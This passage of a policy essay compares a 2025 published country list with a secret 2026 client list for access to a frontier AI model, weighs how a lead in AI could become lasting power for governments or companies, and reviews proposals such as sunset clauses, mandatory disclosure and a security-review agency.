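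They also recommend strong security. A developer can guard its weights closely and still let courts, legislators, opposition parties and foreign governments use the model. The argument about concentrated power is therefore much stronger against the June 2026 order, which restricted use, than against the 2025 rule, which did not restrict remote access. Even under the 2025 rule, whoever held the weights could have cut off everyone else's access.

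### When a lead becomes lasting power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies need years to build products and reorganise their work. They also point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through that slow process. A government or company that keeps a model for its own use can skip it too, and so could still gain too much power too quickly. For example, an intelligence agency could use an unreleased model to break into foreign networks with a few dozen specialists and a small cluster of chips. Slow adoption would then help the agency, since its targets would be slow to improve their defences.

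Slow diffusion protects people from an unreleased capability only if the holder also needs wide adoption to benefit from it. Withholding the model also removes other protections, because outsiders cannot test it, prepare for it or train on its answers, and may not know it exists.

Whether a few holders could gain a decisive advantage depends on how large their lead is, how long it lasts, and how quickly they can use it. Confinement can produce lasting power if the model is good enough for a holder to secure, before others catch up, an advantage that will outlast the lead. If that takes longer than the lead lasts, confinement mostly delays other people's benefits.

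For hacking, T may be a few weeks, while L has recently been four to seven months. The gap in ability can also be large, as it was between Kimi K3 and the best models in the tests on Chrome. An intruder who has copied a ministry's files keeps them after the ministry repairs its software. That is a real advantage, but governments have long stolen one another's secrets without any of them gaining control of the world.

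For an army or a manufacturer that has to reorganise its work first, T is probably several years, so a few months of exclusive access would matter little. In medicine or teaching there may be no rival to defeat, so withholding a model only delays its benefits.

AI research is harder to judge, because a lead can help the leader extend it. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader's new model makes research one and a half times as fast. Six months later the follower has a model as good as that one and gets the same speed-up, but the leader has by then made progress that would have taken nine months at the old pace. The gap in ability has grown by half, though the follower still needs only six months to reach the leader's present position. If each new model speeds up research further, the gap in ability keeps growing while the gap in time stays the same. An adversary six months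 behind could then face a far stronger opponent than it does today. The gap in time would also grow if the follower lacked chips, or had relied on distilling models that the leader no longer released.

A coup is different because the plotters do not need a long lead. If they succeed in a week, it hardly matters that everyone else has the same model six months later. To do without soldiers and officials, though, they would first need AI throughout the armed forces and the civil service. Slow adoption is therefore a safeguard, but it weakens as the state automates its work, and a ban on public access does not slow that automation.

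A short lead also helps in an election, because the date is fixed. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model while denying it to its Democratic counterpart. Two months of early access would be long enough. Nobody knows how much a somewhat better model would help a campaign, and both parties could use the previous generation of models, so the scenario is more convincing as an example of unfairness than as a route to permanent power.

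### A list of countries or a list of clients

The 2025 rule and Annex A, the list of institutions that Commerce cleared for Mythos 5, invite different kinds of abuse.

| | Published country list (2025) | Secret client list (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | BIS, by changing a regulation | The commerce secretary, by letter |
| **Criteria** | Measures against diversion, and likely uses that serve US and allied interests | None published |
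| **Appeal** | A licence application; a government can also lobby for a place | No known procedure |
| **Likely abuse** | Trading a place on the list for unrelated concessions | Rewarding friends and leaving out critics or competitors |
| **Who could notice** | Anyone | Officials, the chosen clients and perhaps the developer |

A government could easily misuse a country list. It might offer Poland a place on the list in return for buying American gas or weapons, and BIS's criteria were vague enough to justify almost any decision. But the Polish government would know what it had been asked for, and every other government could see the result. A president could also use the list only indirectly to reward one American company over another.

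A client list makes that kind of favouritism easy. The Center for American Progress suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. It also fears that officials might secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of its release. These examples are hypothetical, and no evidence has emerged that Annex A worked this way, but the public could not tell if it had.

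Even honest officials will find it hard to be consistent without written criteria. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the administration did not seem to know which safety standards a company had to meet before it could release a model as capable as Mythos. Developers then have to guess what will please the government. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter article, argues that incentives make the voluntary framework created by the June executive order compulsory in practice, because the government helps to choose the trusted partners.

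There is a reasonable argument for keeping secret the names of the institutions that had Mythos 5. A published list would show hackers where to look, and one careless contractor had already let unauthorised users reach an early version. This does not justify hiding the criteria. The government could publish them, tell each rejected applicant why it had failed, and give the names to congressional committees in confidence.

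For a dangerous model, a client list with those additions would be better than a country list, because it can include a well-run hospital in Warsaw and exclude a careless one in Berlin. Without those additions, the country list is safer because, although it treats many people unfairly, it does so in public and gives officials fewer favours to hand out.

### Proposals to limit abuse

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs an unusually good justification: it acts on harm that people expect but have not seen, it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal process of government. The 2025 rule met the first two criteria and, because BIS issued it before considering comments, partly met the third. The letter of 12 June met all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would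 stop, for instance whether they would ban open-weight models or keep AI researchers from moving abroad.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the president relied on, so officials could not avoid them by using export law.

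Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own emergency powers, adequate funding and protection against political and industry pressure. Critics would expect the industry to capture it. He replies that the existing system is already open to capture, because Amazon's chief executive reportedly took his company's findings to the treasury secretary, and within about a day the government had restricted another company's products. An agency with technical staff could at least have tested the findings first. But it would be a single gatekeeper, and Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer several competing regulators.

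*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls more broadly for clear rules on the government's power to punish AI companies. Londoño wants them because he thinks that power threatens protected expression.

An emergency power that expired after 30 days would not have shortened the June order, because Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days. A court would probably have been too slow as well. Compulsory disclosure could have helped within days, because other developers and independent researchers could have checked whether weaker models found the same flaws.

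Expiry dates matter more for long-lasting restrictions. They are a stronger check than a congressional override, because Congress would normally need a two-thirds majority in both houses to overcome a president's veto. If a restriction lapses automatically, the president has to persuade Congress to renew it.

Most of these safeguards would protect American companies and voters. A Polish software company can read a published criterion, but it has no representative in Congress to complain to. Rasser's plan includes a path to mutual recognition, under which allies could accept each other's security reviews. That would give allied governments some part in the decision, if Washington were willing to accept their reviews.
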